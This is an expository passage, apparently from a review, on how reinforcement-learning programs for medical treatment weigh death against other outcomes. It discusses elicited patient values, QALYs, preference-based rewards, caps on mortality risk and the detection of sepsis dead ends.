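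In the time trade-off, the patient considers a shorter life instead of a gamble. The interviewer offers a choice between ten years in the described state and a smaller number of years in full health, then changes the smaller number until the patient has no preference. If that happens at nine years, her value for the state is 9/10, or 0.9.

Many people find the time trade-off easier to answer than the standard gamble, but it doesn't measure how they feel about risk. A patient who hates gambling with her life might answer 0.95 to the standard gamble and 0.85 to the time trade-off, which give death penalties of 285 and 85. The standard gamble suits a program that maximises expected return better, because the program also multiplies outcomes by their probabilities, but many people handle probabilities badly.

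If someone considers a state worse than death, the interviewer changes the gamble so that the certain option is death and the treatment either restores full health or leaves the patient in the bad state. If she finds the two options equally good when the chance of full health is 0.2, her value for the state is −0.25, because 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.25) = 0. In the cancer study's units, that state would need a reward of about −79, which is lower than the reward for death.

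### Adding up the years

A *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by the value of the patient's health during it. Two years at 0.7 followed by three years at 0.5 come to 1.4 + 1.5 = 2.9 QALYs. A program could use this total as its return by setting each month's reward to a twelfth of the patient's current health value.

As with the survival-time reward for lung cancer, death then needs no separate penalty. If a patient would otherwise have lived ten years at a quality weight of 0.8, her death loses 8 QALYs. If she would have lived six months at 0.5, it loses 0.25, whereas a fixed penalty of −60 would be the same in both cases.

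Critics object that QALYs value a year of a disabled person's life below a year of a healthy person's, so a program would gain less by saving the disabled person. A fixed penalty for death avoids this but ignores how long and how well survivors live. Using QALYs also means assuming that a month in a given state of health is worth the same regardless of how long that state has lasted or how little time the patient has left.

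### Doctors' numbers in dose-finding trials

Cancer statisticians were asking doctors for such numbers before most of the sepsis programs existed. Early trials of a new drug have to find a dose that works without too much harm, so someone has to weigh benefit against harm.

In *Dose-finding based on efficacy-toxicity trade-offs*, Thall and Cook (2004) express that judgement as pairs of probabilities. Doctors might say, for example, that a 30% response rate with no toxicity is as good as a 50% response rate with 30% toxicity. The statisticians draw a curve through the equally good pairs, and other curves above and below it for better and worse pairs. After each small group of patients, they re-estimate the rates at every dose and choose the next group's dose by where it falls among the curves. They applied the method to an emergency treatment for stroke.

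Overall response and toxicity rates don't show whether the same patients have both outcomes. Suppose that on each of two doses, half of the patients respond and half have severe toxicity. On the first dose, the patients who respond are also the ones with toxicity, while on the second, toxicity occurs only in those who don't respond. A doctor scores a response without toxicity at 100, a response with toxicity at 70, neither at 40, and toxicity alone at 0. The first dose then averages 55 and the second 50, although both have the same response and toxicity rates.

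Later designs therefore require a score, or *utility*, for every combination of the two outcomes. In *Utility-Based Optimization of Combination Therapy Using Ordinal Toxicity and Efficacy*, Houede, Thall and colleagues (2010) used such scores to choose a pair of doses, one of chemotherapy and one of a biological drug. In *Adaptive Randomization to Improve Utility-Based Dose-Finding with Bivariate Ordinal Outcomes*, Thall and Nguyen (2012) randomised patients among all the doses whose estimated utility was close to the highest. If they had always given the dose that looked best, a few lucky early results could have kept the trial on a mediocre dose.

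Thall and Nguyen also exclude any dose with too high a risk of severe toxicity, whatever its utility, so a badly chosen score can't keep a very toxic dose in the trial. This mattered in their example, a trial of radiotherapy for children with brainstem tumours.

More detailed outcomes require more judgements. In *Parametric dose standardization for optimizing two-agent combinations in a phase I–II trial*, Thall, Nguyen and Zinner (2017) used four levels each of benefit and harm, which makes 16 combinations to score. In *Bayesian Dose-Finding in Two Treatment Cycles Based on the Joint Utility*, Lee, Thall and colleagues (2015) chose doses for two cycles of treatment and compared their objective to the one in reinforcement learning.

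### One doctor's scores for prostate cancer

Wang, Rotnitzky and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of Viable Dynamic Treatment Regimes in a Sequentially Randomized Trial*, show how changing the scores affects a result. They reanalysed a trial of 150 men with advanced prostate cancer. Investigators had randomly assigned each man to one of four chemotherapy combinations (CVD, KA/VE, TEC and TEE). The first time a course was unsuccessful, they randomly switched him to one of the other three. This gives 12 strategies, each with a first combination and a replacement.

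The researchers asked the trial's principal investigator to score every possible result of an eight-week course:

| Result of the course | No toxicity | Toxicity that ends chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable response | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| No favourable response, no severe progression | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Severe progression | 0.1 | 0 |

A course so toxic that nobody could assess the response also scored 0. For this doctor, turning a stable course into a favourable one was worth 0.5, and avoiding severe toxicity was usually worth 0.2. At those values, one extra response would offset two and a half cases of toxicity bad enough to end treatment. A patient could agree or disagree with that trade-off more easily than with a reward of −60.

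Each man's overall score was the average of his scores for the courses he received. Oddly, this can favor men who stopped treatment early. A man who responded once and then had to stop because of toxicity scores 0.8, while a man who responded once and then had two stable courses without toxicity scores 0.67.

The researchers then replaced the doctor's scores with simpler ones. The plainest gave 1 for two favourable courses in a row and 0 for anything else. They also compared survival, which they analysed as a logarithm and which appears here in months:

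| Strategy | Two favourable courses in a row | Doctor's score | Typical survival (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEC, then KA/VE | 0.46 | 0.73 | 26 |
| TEC, then CVD | 0.44 | 0.78 | 22 |
| CVD, then KA/VE | 0.41 | 0.61 | 19 |
| CVD, then TEC | 0.19 | 0.63 | 29 |
| CVD, then TEE | 0.11 | 0.56 | 19 |

In a published comment on the study, Almirall, Lizotte and Murphy blended the two scores and found that the best strategy changes when the doctor's score has a weight of about 0.28. CVD followed by KA/VE dropped from fourth place to eleventh, while CVD followed by TEE came last at every weight. Wang, Rotnitzky and colleagues considered the ranking fairly insensitive to the choice of score.

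The trial was too small to confirm any of these rankings. The switch at 0.28 depends on a gap of 0.02 between two estimates, and the 95% confidence interval for one of them runs from 0.15 to 0.79. The researchers couldn't rule out any of the 12 strategies as the best on any score.

Ranking the strategies by survival gave a very different order. CVD followed by TEC tied for the longest survival but came joint ninth on the doctor's score. That score left out survival because only nine men died during the 32 weeks of the trial. The differences in survival could be due to chance. The researchers suggest they could also mean that some strategies shrink a tumour temporarily while others prolong life. In their reply to the comment, they call quality-adjusted survival "a more honest and ethical tool than using survival time alone".

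A doctor's careful scores are of little use if the patients with the worst results are missing from the data, so it also mattered how researchers counted the men who left the trial. A 2007 analysis by Bembom and van der Laan, which excluded those men, had ranked the strategy of CVD followed by KA/VE first. Nine men on that strategy had left because of severe toxicity or severe progression. The new analysis counted eight of them as failures, and the strategy fell to fourth even on the plain success score.

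### How far people disagree

The prostate scores came from one doctor, and other people might have given very different ones. Slevin, Stubbs and colleagues (1990), in *Attitudes to chemotherapy*, asked 100 people newly diagnosed with cancer what chance of cure would make a harsh course of chemotherapy worthwhile. They also asked 100 matched people without cancer, as well as doctors and nurses. The median patient would accept the treatment for a 1% chance of cure. The median medical oncologist wanted 10%, and the median person without cancer wanted 50%.

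If a cure is worth +15 and there is no other benefit, those answers imply that the treatment's burden is worth 0.15, 1.5 and 7.5 points. The cancer study subtracted 5 points for each month in which toxicity rose sharply, the value of a 33% chance of cure. That penalty would be far too large for the median patient in London.

The figures for professionals are less reliable than those for patients because many professionals didn't reply. The response rate was 78% among medical oncologists, but only 37% among radiotherapists and 30% among nurses. Non-response is still unlikely to explain a fifty-fold difference between patients and people without cancer. People who may soon die have a reason to value a small chance of benefit, and healthy people can only imagine being in their situation.

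Patients also disagree with each other. Silvestri and colleagues, in *Preferences for chemotherapy in patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer* (1998), described a patient with four months to live and asked how much extra survival would justify chemotherapy with mild or severe side effects. The severe side effects could put the patient in hospital and carried a 1% chance of death. The median answer was 4.5 months for the mild version and 9 months for the severe one. Some people would have accepted chemotherapy for one extra week, while others would have refused it even for two extra years. Unlike those in London, the people in this study had already had chemotherapy, and they were asked about extra months rather than a cure.

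Interviewing the same patient before and after treatment could produce different reward weights, because experience can change what people want. The review *Expectations of outcomes in patients with colorectal cancer* reports that patients tended to overestimate the benefits of chemotherapy, and that having it often changed how they wanted to receive it.

### Outcomes that patients rate below death

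A penalty for death usually makes death the worst possible outcome. Rubin, Buehler and Halpern tested this assumption in *States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses* (2016). They asked 180 seriously ill patients aged 60 or over, hospitalized in Philadelphia, to rate various conditions on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death".

HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients* reports that about 69% of patients rated bowel and bladder incontinence as no better than death, 67% said the same of depending on a breathing tube, and 54% said it of needing care around the clock. But more than 70% rated life in a wheelchair as somewhat or much better than death.

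A sepsis program that gives +15 for survival and −15 for death gives the full +15 even when the survivor will never breathe without a machine. Two-thirds of these patients would have rated that outcome no higher than death. A larger penalty for death would only push the learned policy further toward that outcome. Giving severe disability its own reward would fix this, and that reward could be lower than the one for death for some patients and higher for others.

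Interviews with patients help explain the ratings. In a 2022 episode of the podcast SAGE Palliative Medicine, Catherine Auriemma described a study of 29 older adults with serious illnesses. The reasons they most often gave for considering a state as bad as death, or worse, were being a burden to loved ones and losing the ability to connect with other people. Neither is in the hospital records that most programs learn from, and an organ-failure score is a poor substitute for either.

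People may not mean these ratings literally. The Pennsylvania Gazette reports that none of the 180 patients had a limit on life-sustaining treatment in their records. Perhaps nobody had asked them, or they would have wanted the treatment anyway. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients with Permanent Loss*, an article about people who have lost their cognitive capacities, warns that calling a state worse than death may not express a wish to die. Advisory Board's *What's worse than death?* (2016) quotes Rubin's team as cautioning that patients may also underestimate how well they would adapt.

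How people value a health state also depends on the situation in which they imagine it. *Does context matter?* used the EQ-5D-5L, a standard questionnaire that describes health by five levels on each of five dimensions, giving 3,125 possible states. The researchers had people in three countries choose between such states and estimated values from the choices. When the description added that the person had three months to live and limited support, the share of states valued as worse than death rose from 12.2% to 24.6% in the United Kingdom, from 15.5% to 32.5% in Australia, and from 5.3% to 14.7% in Ireland.

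This may be consistent, since severe pain is worse when the patient also has little support and no prospect of recovery. But it counts against the QALY assumption that a month in a given state always has the same value, and against using one set of values for both curable and dying patients.

### Fitting the treatment to the patient's answers

If patients disagree this much, an average can be wrong for most of them. Three patients who are clinically identical to the one in the first table might answer 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. Their average answer is 0.883, which gives a death penalty of about 114 and a low dose for everyone. That dose suits the second patient, but by their own answers, the first should have a high dose and the third no drug.

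In 2018, Butler, Laber, Davis and Kosorok proposed a method that weights two outcomes, such as fewer symptoms and fewer side effects, according to each patient's preferences. Patients fill in a questionnaire about those preferences. A statistical model of the kind used to estimate ability from test answers then calculates how likely each possible weighting is for each patient. The method combines this with estimates of each treatment's effects and recommends the treatment with the best expected result for that patient. The researchers illustrated the method with data from a trial of schizophrenia drugs.

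In the earlier comparison of hypothetical schizophrenia drugs, drug A scores only 0.02 higher than drug B when the weight on symptoms is 0.6. If a patient's answers suggest a weight between 0.4 and 0.8, with an average of 0.6, the program recommends A by that small margin. The answers to a few more questions could easily reverse the recommendation, and a doctor who saw only the name of the drug wouldn't know that.

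The method is harder to use where death is a likely outcome. People with schizophrenia who have tried several drugs can say which side effects they mind most. But nobody can compare death with disability from experience, and patients with severe sepsis are often too ill or too heavily sedated to fill in a questionnaire. Relatives would have to answer for them, or the program would have to use preferences the patients had stated earlier.

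### Inferring the weights from doctors' choices

*Inverse reinforcement learning* needs no interviews because it looks for a reward function that would explain recorded decisions. The designer lists the outcomes that might matter, and the program assigns each an initial weight. It works out the best policy for those weights, compares that policy with what doctors did, and adjusts the weights to bring the two closer. Yu, Liu and Zhao obtained the seven weights in their study of ventilators and sedatives this way.

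Many reward functions fit the same decisions. If a doctor gives the low dose to the chemotherapy patient, the penalty she places on death could be anything between 64 and 225. If she also gives the low dose to a second patient, for whom it is best when the penalty is between 150 and 400, the range narrows to between 150 and 225. More patients narrow it further, but only if the choice between doses is close for some of them. A reward of zero for everything also fits any decision, since it makes every treatment equally good, so the designer has to add rules that exclude such reward functions.

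Doctors' choices also depend on their beliefs. Suppose a doctor's true death penalty is 50, but she thinks the high dose kills 15% of patients when it really kills 10%. On her figures, the low dose is better at any penalty above 37.5, so she gives it. A program that uses the real risk would infer that her penalty is above 64, treating her mistake about the drug as a strong aversion to death.

Habit and circumstance distort the weights in the same way. A doctor may give less fluid because the hospital's protocol sets a limit, or discharge a patient because another one needs the bed. A reward function inferred from her decisions would reward both choices as if she had wanted them for her patients. Perera and colleagues have a related worry that learned policies in general may appear to improve on current practice when they are elaborate imitations of flawed decisions. Even without these problems,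 the weights would be the doctors' own, and the London study suggests that doctors and patients can differ tenfold. Researchers can also ask doctors to rank whole patient courses, which is closer to an interview and belongs with the methods that need no numerical penalty for death.

### Is an elicited number better than a hand-set one?

Critics of elicitation can point to most of the evidence above. Answers change with the interview method, the description of the health state and the patient's experience, and an average hides large disagreements. A survey number may also look more scientific than it is, because readers who can see that −60 is a guess might not question −113.7.

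The usual reply is that a designer who picks −60 makes the same judgement without asking anyone. This is a good argument against leaving the choice to the designer, whose preferences have no special authority and who may not have noticed making a judgement. If the public's answers are unstable, a designer's unexamined answer is unlikely to be more stable. But any particular elicited number may still be wrong, and an average from the wrong group could do more harm than a guess. Using healthy people's values, for instance, would have denied harsh chemotherapy to many of the London patients who wanted it.

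The interviews are better at producing a range than a single number. If patients' answers to the standard gamble mostly fall between 0.80 and 0.95, designers can train policies with death penalties from 60 to 285 and see which patients' recommended treatments change. Patients who get the same recommendation across that range don't need an interview. The chemotherapy patient gets three different recommendations within it, so her doctor should interview her.

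## Methods that do without a death penalty

Doctors can usually say which of two patients did better, even if they can't say whether a death should score −60 or −285. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), Cheng and colleagues objected to the score of −60 and trained a program on such comparisons instead. Other researchers set a limit on the risk of death, or train a program only to recognise patients whom no treatment can save. None of these methods requires an explicit death penalty, but most still imply one.

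### Ranking courses of treatment

Cheng and colleagues compare two courses of treatment for the same simulated cancer patient by three rules:

- If she survives one course and dies on the other, the one she survives is better.
- If she dies on both, neither is better.
- If she survives both, one course is better only if it is at least as good on both the highest toxicity during the six months and the tumour size at the end.

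Four possible courses show how this works:

| Course | Survived? | Highest toxicity | Final tumour size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | Yes | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | Yes | 2.6 | 0 |
| 4 | No | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Course 1 is better than course 2 on both measures. Courses 1 and 3 are not ranked against each other, because one has less toxicity and the other a smaller tumour. All three rank above course 4, although it has the lowest toxicity.

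The program turns such comparisons into a policy in repeated rounds:

1. For a patient in a given condition, it simulates each of four doses (0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0) for the coming month, followed by its current policy.
2. It compares the resulting courses. If courses that start with one dose beat courses that start with another more often than they lose to them, the first dose is better for this patient.
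3. It fits a statistical model for each of the six pairs of doses, which predicts the better dose from the patient's toxicity and tumour size.
4. For a new patient, the six models vote, and the dose with the most votes becomes the new policy's choice.

The rounds stop when the policy barely changes, or after ten. The program can learn even from a comparison between two poor doses, whereas older versions of this procedure learned only from cases in which one action was clearly the best. Cheng and colleagues tested both kinds on two standard control problems, balancing a pole and driving a car out of a valley. As the number of possible actions grew from 3 to 17, the older kind's success rates fell, while the ranking method's stayed about the same.

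They then trained the method on 1,000 simulated cancer patients and tested it on 200 new ones, comparing its average toxicity and tumour size with those of the four constant doses. The learned policy lay outside the *convex hull* of the constant doses, the region covering every random mixture of them, so no such mixture could have matched it on both measures. A policy that picked doses at random fell inside the region.

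So the learned policy beats every constant dose for at least some ways of weighing toxicity against tumour size, but not all, because constant doses of 0.1 and 0.4 led to lower toxicity. The article gives no death rates, although the method puts survival first.

### What counting wins leaves out

Survival comes first within each comparison, but not when the program counts the wins. Suppose that dose A kills 12% of patients and dose B kills 2%, while survivors on dose A often do slightly better on both measures. A hundred comparisons might come out like this:

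| Result | Comparisons | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Only the patient on dose A survives | 2 | A |
| Only the patient on dose B survives | 12 | B |
| Both survive, A slightly better on both measures | 52 | A |
| Both survive, neither better on both measures | 34 | None |

Dose A wins 54 comparisons and dose B wins 12, so the program recommends A even though it causes ten more deaths per hundred patients. This happens because the program counts a life saved as one win, the same as a marginally smaller tumour with no extra toxicity.

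This is probably uncommon in the cancer simulator, where the drug adds as much toxicity as it removes tumour. A survivor on one dose will therefore seldom have both a smaller tumour and less toxicity than a survivor on another. If no pair of survivors has a winner, only survival counts. With a survival probability of *p* on one dose and *q* on the other, the first dose wins with probability p(1 − q) and loses with probability q(1 − p). The first probability is larger exactly when *p* is larger than *q*, so the program picks the dose with the best chance of survival, as it would with a reward for survival alone.

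Counting wins can also go round in a circle. In 2024, Yazzourh, Savy and colleagues, in *Construction de récompenses par apprentissage par préférences*, described an extended version of the rule from 2012, in which the patient who lives longer wins and only two deaths at the same time have no ranking. Suppose that three treatments each lead to one of three survival times, with equal probability:

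| Treatment | Possible survival (months) |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 4 or 9 |
| B | 1, 6 or 8 |
| C | 3, 5 or 7 |

Patients on A outlive patients on B in five of the nine possible pairings. The same is true of patients on B compared with C, and of patients on C compared with A. No treatment is best by this rule, and all three have the same average of 5 months. The voting step always gives an answer, but it can depend on which other treatments are on the list.

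Within a comparison, putting survival first has the same effect as an unlimited death penalty, because no amount of toxicity can outweigh a death. Such a rule would override the patients in Philadelphia who rated life on a breathing tube as no better than death. Cheng and colleagues removed the cancer study's thresholds and scores, but they chose to count peak toxicity and ignore its duration, and to treat a death in month one as no worse than a death in month six.

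### Turning rankings back into rewards

Many researchers use rankings to fit a reward function, and then train a policy on it in the ordinary way. They mostly rely on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons. If two courses have total rewards R₁ and R₂, the model gives the probability that the first wins as

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

The higher total's chance of winning depends only on the gap between the totals. It is 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1, and 98% for a gap of 4. Fitting the model means adjusting the reward function until these probabilities match the recorded rankings as closely as possible.

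A death penalty comes out of the fit even though nobody put one in. Suppose that doctors compare whole courses and prefer those that end in a cure to those that end with a remaining tumour 73% of the time, a gap of 1. The penalty for death then depends on how often they prefer survival with a tumour to death:

| Preferred survival with a tumour to death | Gap | Death penalty if a cure is worth +15 |
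|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.9 | 44 |
| 98% | 3.9 | 59 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 104 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

In this model, the fitted gap between two outcomes reflects how consistently doctors prefer one to the other, not how much the difference matters. If every doctor prefers survival in every comparison, the best-fitting gap is infinite, and the value obtained depends on technical settings such as when training stops. The same would happen with mild nausea if doctors compared otherwise identical courses, since nobody prefers having it. Estimating how much nausea matters relative to death requires comparisons in which one course is better on one outcome and worse on the other, and people have to disagree about some of them.

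Yazzourh and colleagues plan to have doctors rank treatment courses from the cancer simulator. The group, which includes Michael Kosorok, a co-author of the original cancer study, also calls the −60 penalty for death arbitrary. They intend to fit a regression model whose weights doctors can read, then compare the resulting policy with one trained on hand-made rewards. The proposal has no results yet.

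### Rankings from a programmed goal

*Treatment Recommendation with Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Kamra and Liu, 2021) tested rewards learned from rankings on simulated cancer and sepsis. Two programs treat the same simulated patient, and software, rather than a doctor, ranks the two courses of treatment by a fixed treatment goal. A neural network learns a reward function from these rankings, and both programs then train on that reward.

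For cancer, one goal was survival alone. Another put survival first and ranked survivors by the sum of their final tumour size and toxicity. These are the averages over ten training runs:

| Method | Survival | Tumour size plus toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant dose (0.4) | 19.9% | 2.22 |
| Ranking method of Cheng and colleagues | 21.8% | 2.21 |
| Hand-made rewards from the 2009 cancer study | 18.8% | 2.28 |
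| +1 for survival, −1 for death | 27.0% | 1.16 |
| Best weighted sum found by search | 29.0% | 0.66 |
| Fitted reward, survival goal | 31.5% | 0.46 |
| Fitted reward, survival and side effects | 31.3% | 0.39 |

The fitted rewards did best on both measures. But when survival is the only goal, a reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death already matches that goal exactly, so the extra 4.5 percentage points must come from easier learning. A fitted reward gives feedback every month, whereas the +1 or −1 arrives only at the end. Xu and colleagues found that programs trained on hand-set rewards settled on different policies depending on the random seed, and their survival rates varied about twice as much between runs.

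They also tried survival and death rewards of many sizes, from 1 to 100, and the sizes that worked best differed between three random seeds. Without discounting, all these reward functions have the same best policy, so the differences mainly show that training was unreliable and are of little help in deciding how bad death should be.

The absolute figures should also be read with caution. Zhao's dissertation reported 37.7% six-month survival on a constant dose of 0.4, nearly twice the rate in this study, so the two versions of the simulator can't be identical. Policies trained on the hand-made rewards beat every constant dose in the dissertation but did worse than the best constant dose in this study, which used a different learning algorithm.

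Xu and colleagues argue that weighted sums do not reflect the priority of survival. In their search, each weight was 1, 2, 4 or 8, so survival never counted more than eight times as much as a side effect. A weight of 50 for survival might have made its priority clear.

How the researchers handled unranked pairs had a large effect on survival. Only about 2,000 of every 10,000 pairs had a winner under the survival goal, because in the rest both patients lived or both died. Leaving out the unranked pairs led to poor survival. When the researchers instead labeled each course in such a pair as having a 50% chance of winning, survival rose above 30%. But this label changes what the data mean, because it treats two deaths as equally bad, whereas Cheng and colleagues did not rank them against each other at all.

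In the sepsis simulator, the program decided when to filter a patient's blood in two-hour sessions. Compared with a hand-set reward, the fitted rewards led to slightly higher survival with 7% or 15% fewer sessions, depending on how the program used them. A weighted sum led to the fewest sessions but also to more deaths.

### Rankings from discharge summaries

Doctors already describe how each patient did when they write a discharge summary. Tan and colleagues had a language model read these summaries for sepsis patients and score each course from 1 to 5:

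| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Died after a rapid decline that doctors might have been able to change |
| 2 | Died after a long or largely irreversible illness |
| 3 | Survived with severe unresolved complications |
| 4 | Survived with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survived with good recovery |

The language model also rated how much each summary revealed about sepsis treatment, so that vague summaries would count less. Three clinicians independently scored 150 of the summaries. The model gave exactly the same score as a clinician 72% of the time, and two clinicians agreed with each other 74% of the time. Almost all disagreements were by one point.

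Tan and colleagues then paired patients with different scores and fitted a reward function with a version of the Bradley–Terry model. Training pushes the two patients' total rewards apart, with a wider target margin when their scores differ by more. The margin depends only on the difference in scores, so the step from death after a long illness to survival with severe complications (2 to 3) has the same margin as the step from partial to good recovery (4 to 5). Many patients would consider the first step much larger, and some would rank death above survival with severe complications.

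The scale also scores a death that doctors might have prevented lower than an inevitable one, which makes sense for judging care, though both patients died. The instructions tell the language model to strongly favour a score of 3 for a survivor who moves to hospice care or declines further escalation of treatment. That score would lower the value of the preceding treatment even if the patient had made the choice after careful thought.

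Hospital records also differ from the simulations in that they contain only one course per patient, so each pair compares two different people rather than two courses for the same patient. The healthier person will often be ranked higher whatever the treatment. The fitted reward can therefore give higher scores for being less ill at the start, which dosing cannot change.

### Comparing the notes with other rewards

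Using the same algorithm throughout, Tan and colleagues compared the fitted reward with three alternatives: survival alone, a mixture of SOFA, lactate and survival, and a reward based on NEWS2, a score that hospitals use to spot deteriorating patients from their vital signs. For the policy learned from each reward, they measured how far the doctors' doses were from its recommendations and related that distance to the patients' outcomes. They adjusted for age, other illnesses and four measures of severity.

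These are the differences in outcome for patients whose doctors' doses were one standard deviation further from the policy:

| Reward used in training | Odds of dying in hospital | Days alive without organ support (of 7) | Hours until shock resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | 62% higher | 0.84 fewer | 7.8 more |
| Survival only | 65% higher | 0.62 fewer | 5.1 more |
| SOFA, lactate and survival | 65% higher | 0.64 fewer | 5.4 more |
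| NEWS2 | 36% higher | 0.49 fewer | 6.5 more |
| None (random doses) | 1% lower | 0.21 more | 4.2 fewer |

The reward based on the notes did about as well on mortality as the two rewards with a large survival term, and it had the strongest association with recovery. The ranking was similar among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, but there the confidence intervals for the notes-based and survival-only rewards overlapped on both recovery measures.

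The row for random doses gives reason to doubt the whole table, because adjusting for severity evidently didn't remove the confounding. Patients whose doctors departed further from random doses came out of shock 4.2 hours sooner, although random doses have no medical merit. This is probably because doctors give many patients little or no fluid and vasopressor, which is far from the average random dose, and these patients tend to be less ill. The researchers call the random policy's associations weak or inconsistent, but the 4.2-hour association is more than half as large as the one for the notes.

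The recovery measures also favour any policy that recommends few vasopressors. A day on vasopressors can't count as a day without organ support, and shock can't count as resolved while a patient receives them. The policy trained on notes recommended minimal treatment for less severely ill patients, so doctors who departed from it often gave more vasopressor, which worsens both measures by definition. The same problem affects the finding that departures from this policy went with more fluid and more vasopressor.

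The NEWS2 reward is a weak competitor because the researchers' design can score an early death above survival. Every four hours it subtracts the patient's NEWS2 score divided by 20, and a death subtracts only 1. Ignoring discounting, a patient who holds a score of 8 and survives all 18 steps loses 6.8 points, while a patient with the same score who dies at the third step loses 1.8. The policy's weaker association with survival is therefore unsurprising.

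Tan and colleagues describe their results as associations, not causal effects. In their most convincing check, they shuffled the scores among patients and refitted the reward. Its correlations with outcomes nearly vanished, so the original reward did capture some information from the notes. Unlike a reward for survival alone, the original reward can distinguish a survivor who needs permanent dialysis from one who goes home well.

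The result is still a set of numbers, but they are inside a neural network and harder to read than an explicit −60. They depend on the source of the rankings, whether a doctor, a programmed goal or a language model with a page of instructions. Yunfan Zhao similarly argues in his review that learning rewards from preferences or language may make them easier to specify but does not remove the value judgement. He wants researchers to be able to trace each part of the reward back to what a particular person said.

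### A cap on the risk of death

Another way to avoid a death penalty is to take death out of the reward and limit its probability instead. In a *constrained decision process*, the program maximises a policy's expected benefit B while keeping its probability of death P at or below a cap *c*. A committee could set the cap at 5% without deciding how many cures are worth one death.

The standard way to solve such a problem brings the penalty back. It combines the benefit and the cap in one formula,

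B − λ(P − c),

where λ (lambda) is a *Lagrange multiplier*. The program raises λ while its policy breaks the cap and lowers it, though never below zero, while there is room to spare. For any fixed λ, the term λc is the same for every policy, so the program is simply maximising B − λP. That is an ordinary return with a death penalty of λ.

The chemotherapy patient from the earlier sections (high dose: 50% cured, 10% dead; low dose: 20% and 3%; no drug: 5% and 2%) shows what λ comes to. If a cure is worth +15 and the cap applies to the average over many such patients, the best policies are:

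| Cap on deaths | Best policy | Death penalty λ |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | High dose for everyone | 0 |
| 5% | High dose for 2 in 7 patients, low dose for the rest | 64 |
| 2.5% | Low dose for half, no drug for half | 225 |
| 1% | Impossible | – |

When designers set the penalty by hand, her best treatment switched at penalties of 64 and 225. With deaths capped at 5%, the high and low doses score equally at a penalty of 64, and the program mixes them in the proportion at which exactly 5% of patients die.

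Nobody on the committee chose λ = 64, and the value can change without anyone noticing. Suppose the high dose kills 20% of the patients who receive it instead of 10%. Under the same 5% cap, fewer patients now receive it, about 2 in 17. But λ, the implied penalty for a death, falls by more than half, to 26, even though the drug is more dangerous. This happens because relaxing the cap would now add fewer cures for each extra death.

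Deaths carry no penalty as long as the death rate stays below the cap. With a cap of 12%, the program would rank a treatment that cures 51% of patients and kills 11% above one that cures 50% and kills 3%. A designer can prevent this by also keeping a death penalty in the benefit, but then has to choose the size of that penalty.

When the cap applies to the average risk across patients, two identical patients can receive different doses. In the second row of the table, a lottery assigns the doses to keep the average within the cap. A separate 5% cap for each patient would give everyone the low dose. But some intensive care patients have a 40% risk of death whatever doctors do, so no policy could meet that cap for them. The cap would have to apply to the risk that treatment adds, which is harder to estimate from records.

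Yunfan Zhao warns that limits on average risk may not be enough when a rare violation is severe, and suggests that programs may also need limits on particular actions and a clinician with the authority to overrule the program. Zhao also argues that firm clinical prohibitions shouldn't exist only as large negative rewards. This argument is strongest when the prohibition is on an action. If a hospital wants a program never to give penicillin to a patient with a known severe allergy, it can remove penicillin from that patient's list of possible treatments. This rules the drug out completely, which no finite penalty can do, and the hospital doesn't need to choose the size of a penalty.

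Death can't be ruled out in the same way, because every option, including no treatment, carries some risk of it. A limit on deaths therefore has to be a number, which someone must choose just as they would a penalty. Doctors and patients can understand a cap such as "at most 5% die" more easily than a penalty of "−64". But a cap hides the exchange rate between cures and deaths unless the designers also report λ.

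### Recognising dead ends

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), Fatemi, Killian and colleagues look for treatments to avoid instead of the best treatment. They define a *dead end* as a condition in which a patient will die whatever treatment follows. A patient may reach one many hours before dying.

One method trains two networks with separate rewards and no discounting. The first network's reward is −1 for death and 0 for everything else, while the second's is +1 for survival and 0 for everything else. Under the first reward, every patient's return is −1 or 0, so an average return of −0.8 means that 80% of patients die. A treatment's Q-value in this network, with its sign reversed, is the patient's risk of death after receiving it, assuming the best possible care from then on. At a dead end, where the patient will die whatever the treatment,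 every treatment has a value of exactly −1.

The number −1 involves no judgement about how bad death is, because death and survival are the only outcomes. The method avoids having to weigh death against other outcomes by leaving out pain, disability and everything else patients care about.

Fatemi and colleagues use these values in a rule that they prove mathematically. For example, if a treatment leaves a patient with at least an 80% risk of reaching a dead end or dying at once, a policy should choose it no more than 20% of the time. The rule is better for ruling out treatments than for choosing among them. If a patient has only two options, each with a 60% risk, the rule allows each at most 40% of the time, which leaves 20% of the time with no permitted treatment. At a true dead end, the rule permits no treatment at all.

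The researchers use the values to raise flags. They trained the networks on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and tested them on 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died. They raise a red flag when the first network's value is at or below −0.25 and the second's is at or below 0.75. For a yellow flag, the thresholds are −0.15 and 0.85. They judge a patient's condition by the median value across the 25 possible treatments, because the highest value is more likely to be an error.

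Their main findings were:

- Among patients who died, the program gave a red flag to more than 12% of the treatments they received 24 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.6%.
- It judged that 2.7% of the patients who died had already reached a dead end 48 hours before, with a false positive rate of 0.2%.
- About a third of the patients who died stayed on a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.
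- The estimated values began to fall 4 to 8 hours before the first flag.

Survivors outnumber deaths by more than nine to one, so even a low false positive rate can flag many survivors relative to the number of deaths flagged. If every test patient had records going back 48 hours, 2.7% of the patients who died would be about eight people and 0.2% of the survivors about five, so about five of the thirteen people in a supposed dead end would have left intensive care alive. Long-lasting red flags are much more informative, because they would cover about 92 patients who died and 13 who survived.

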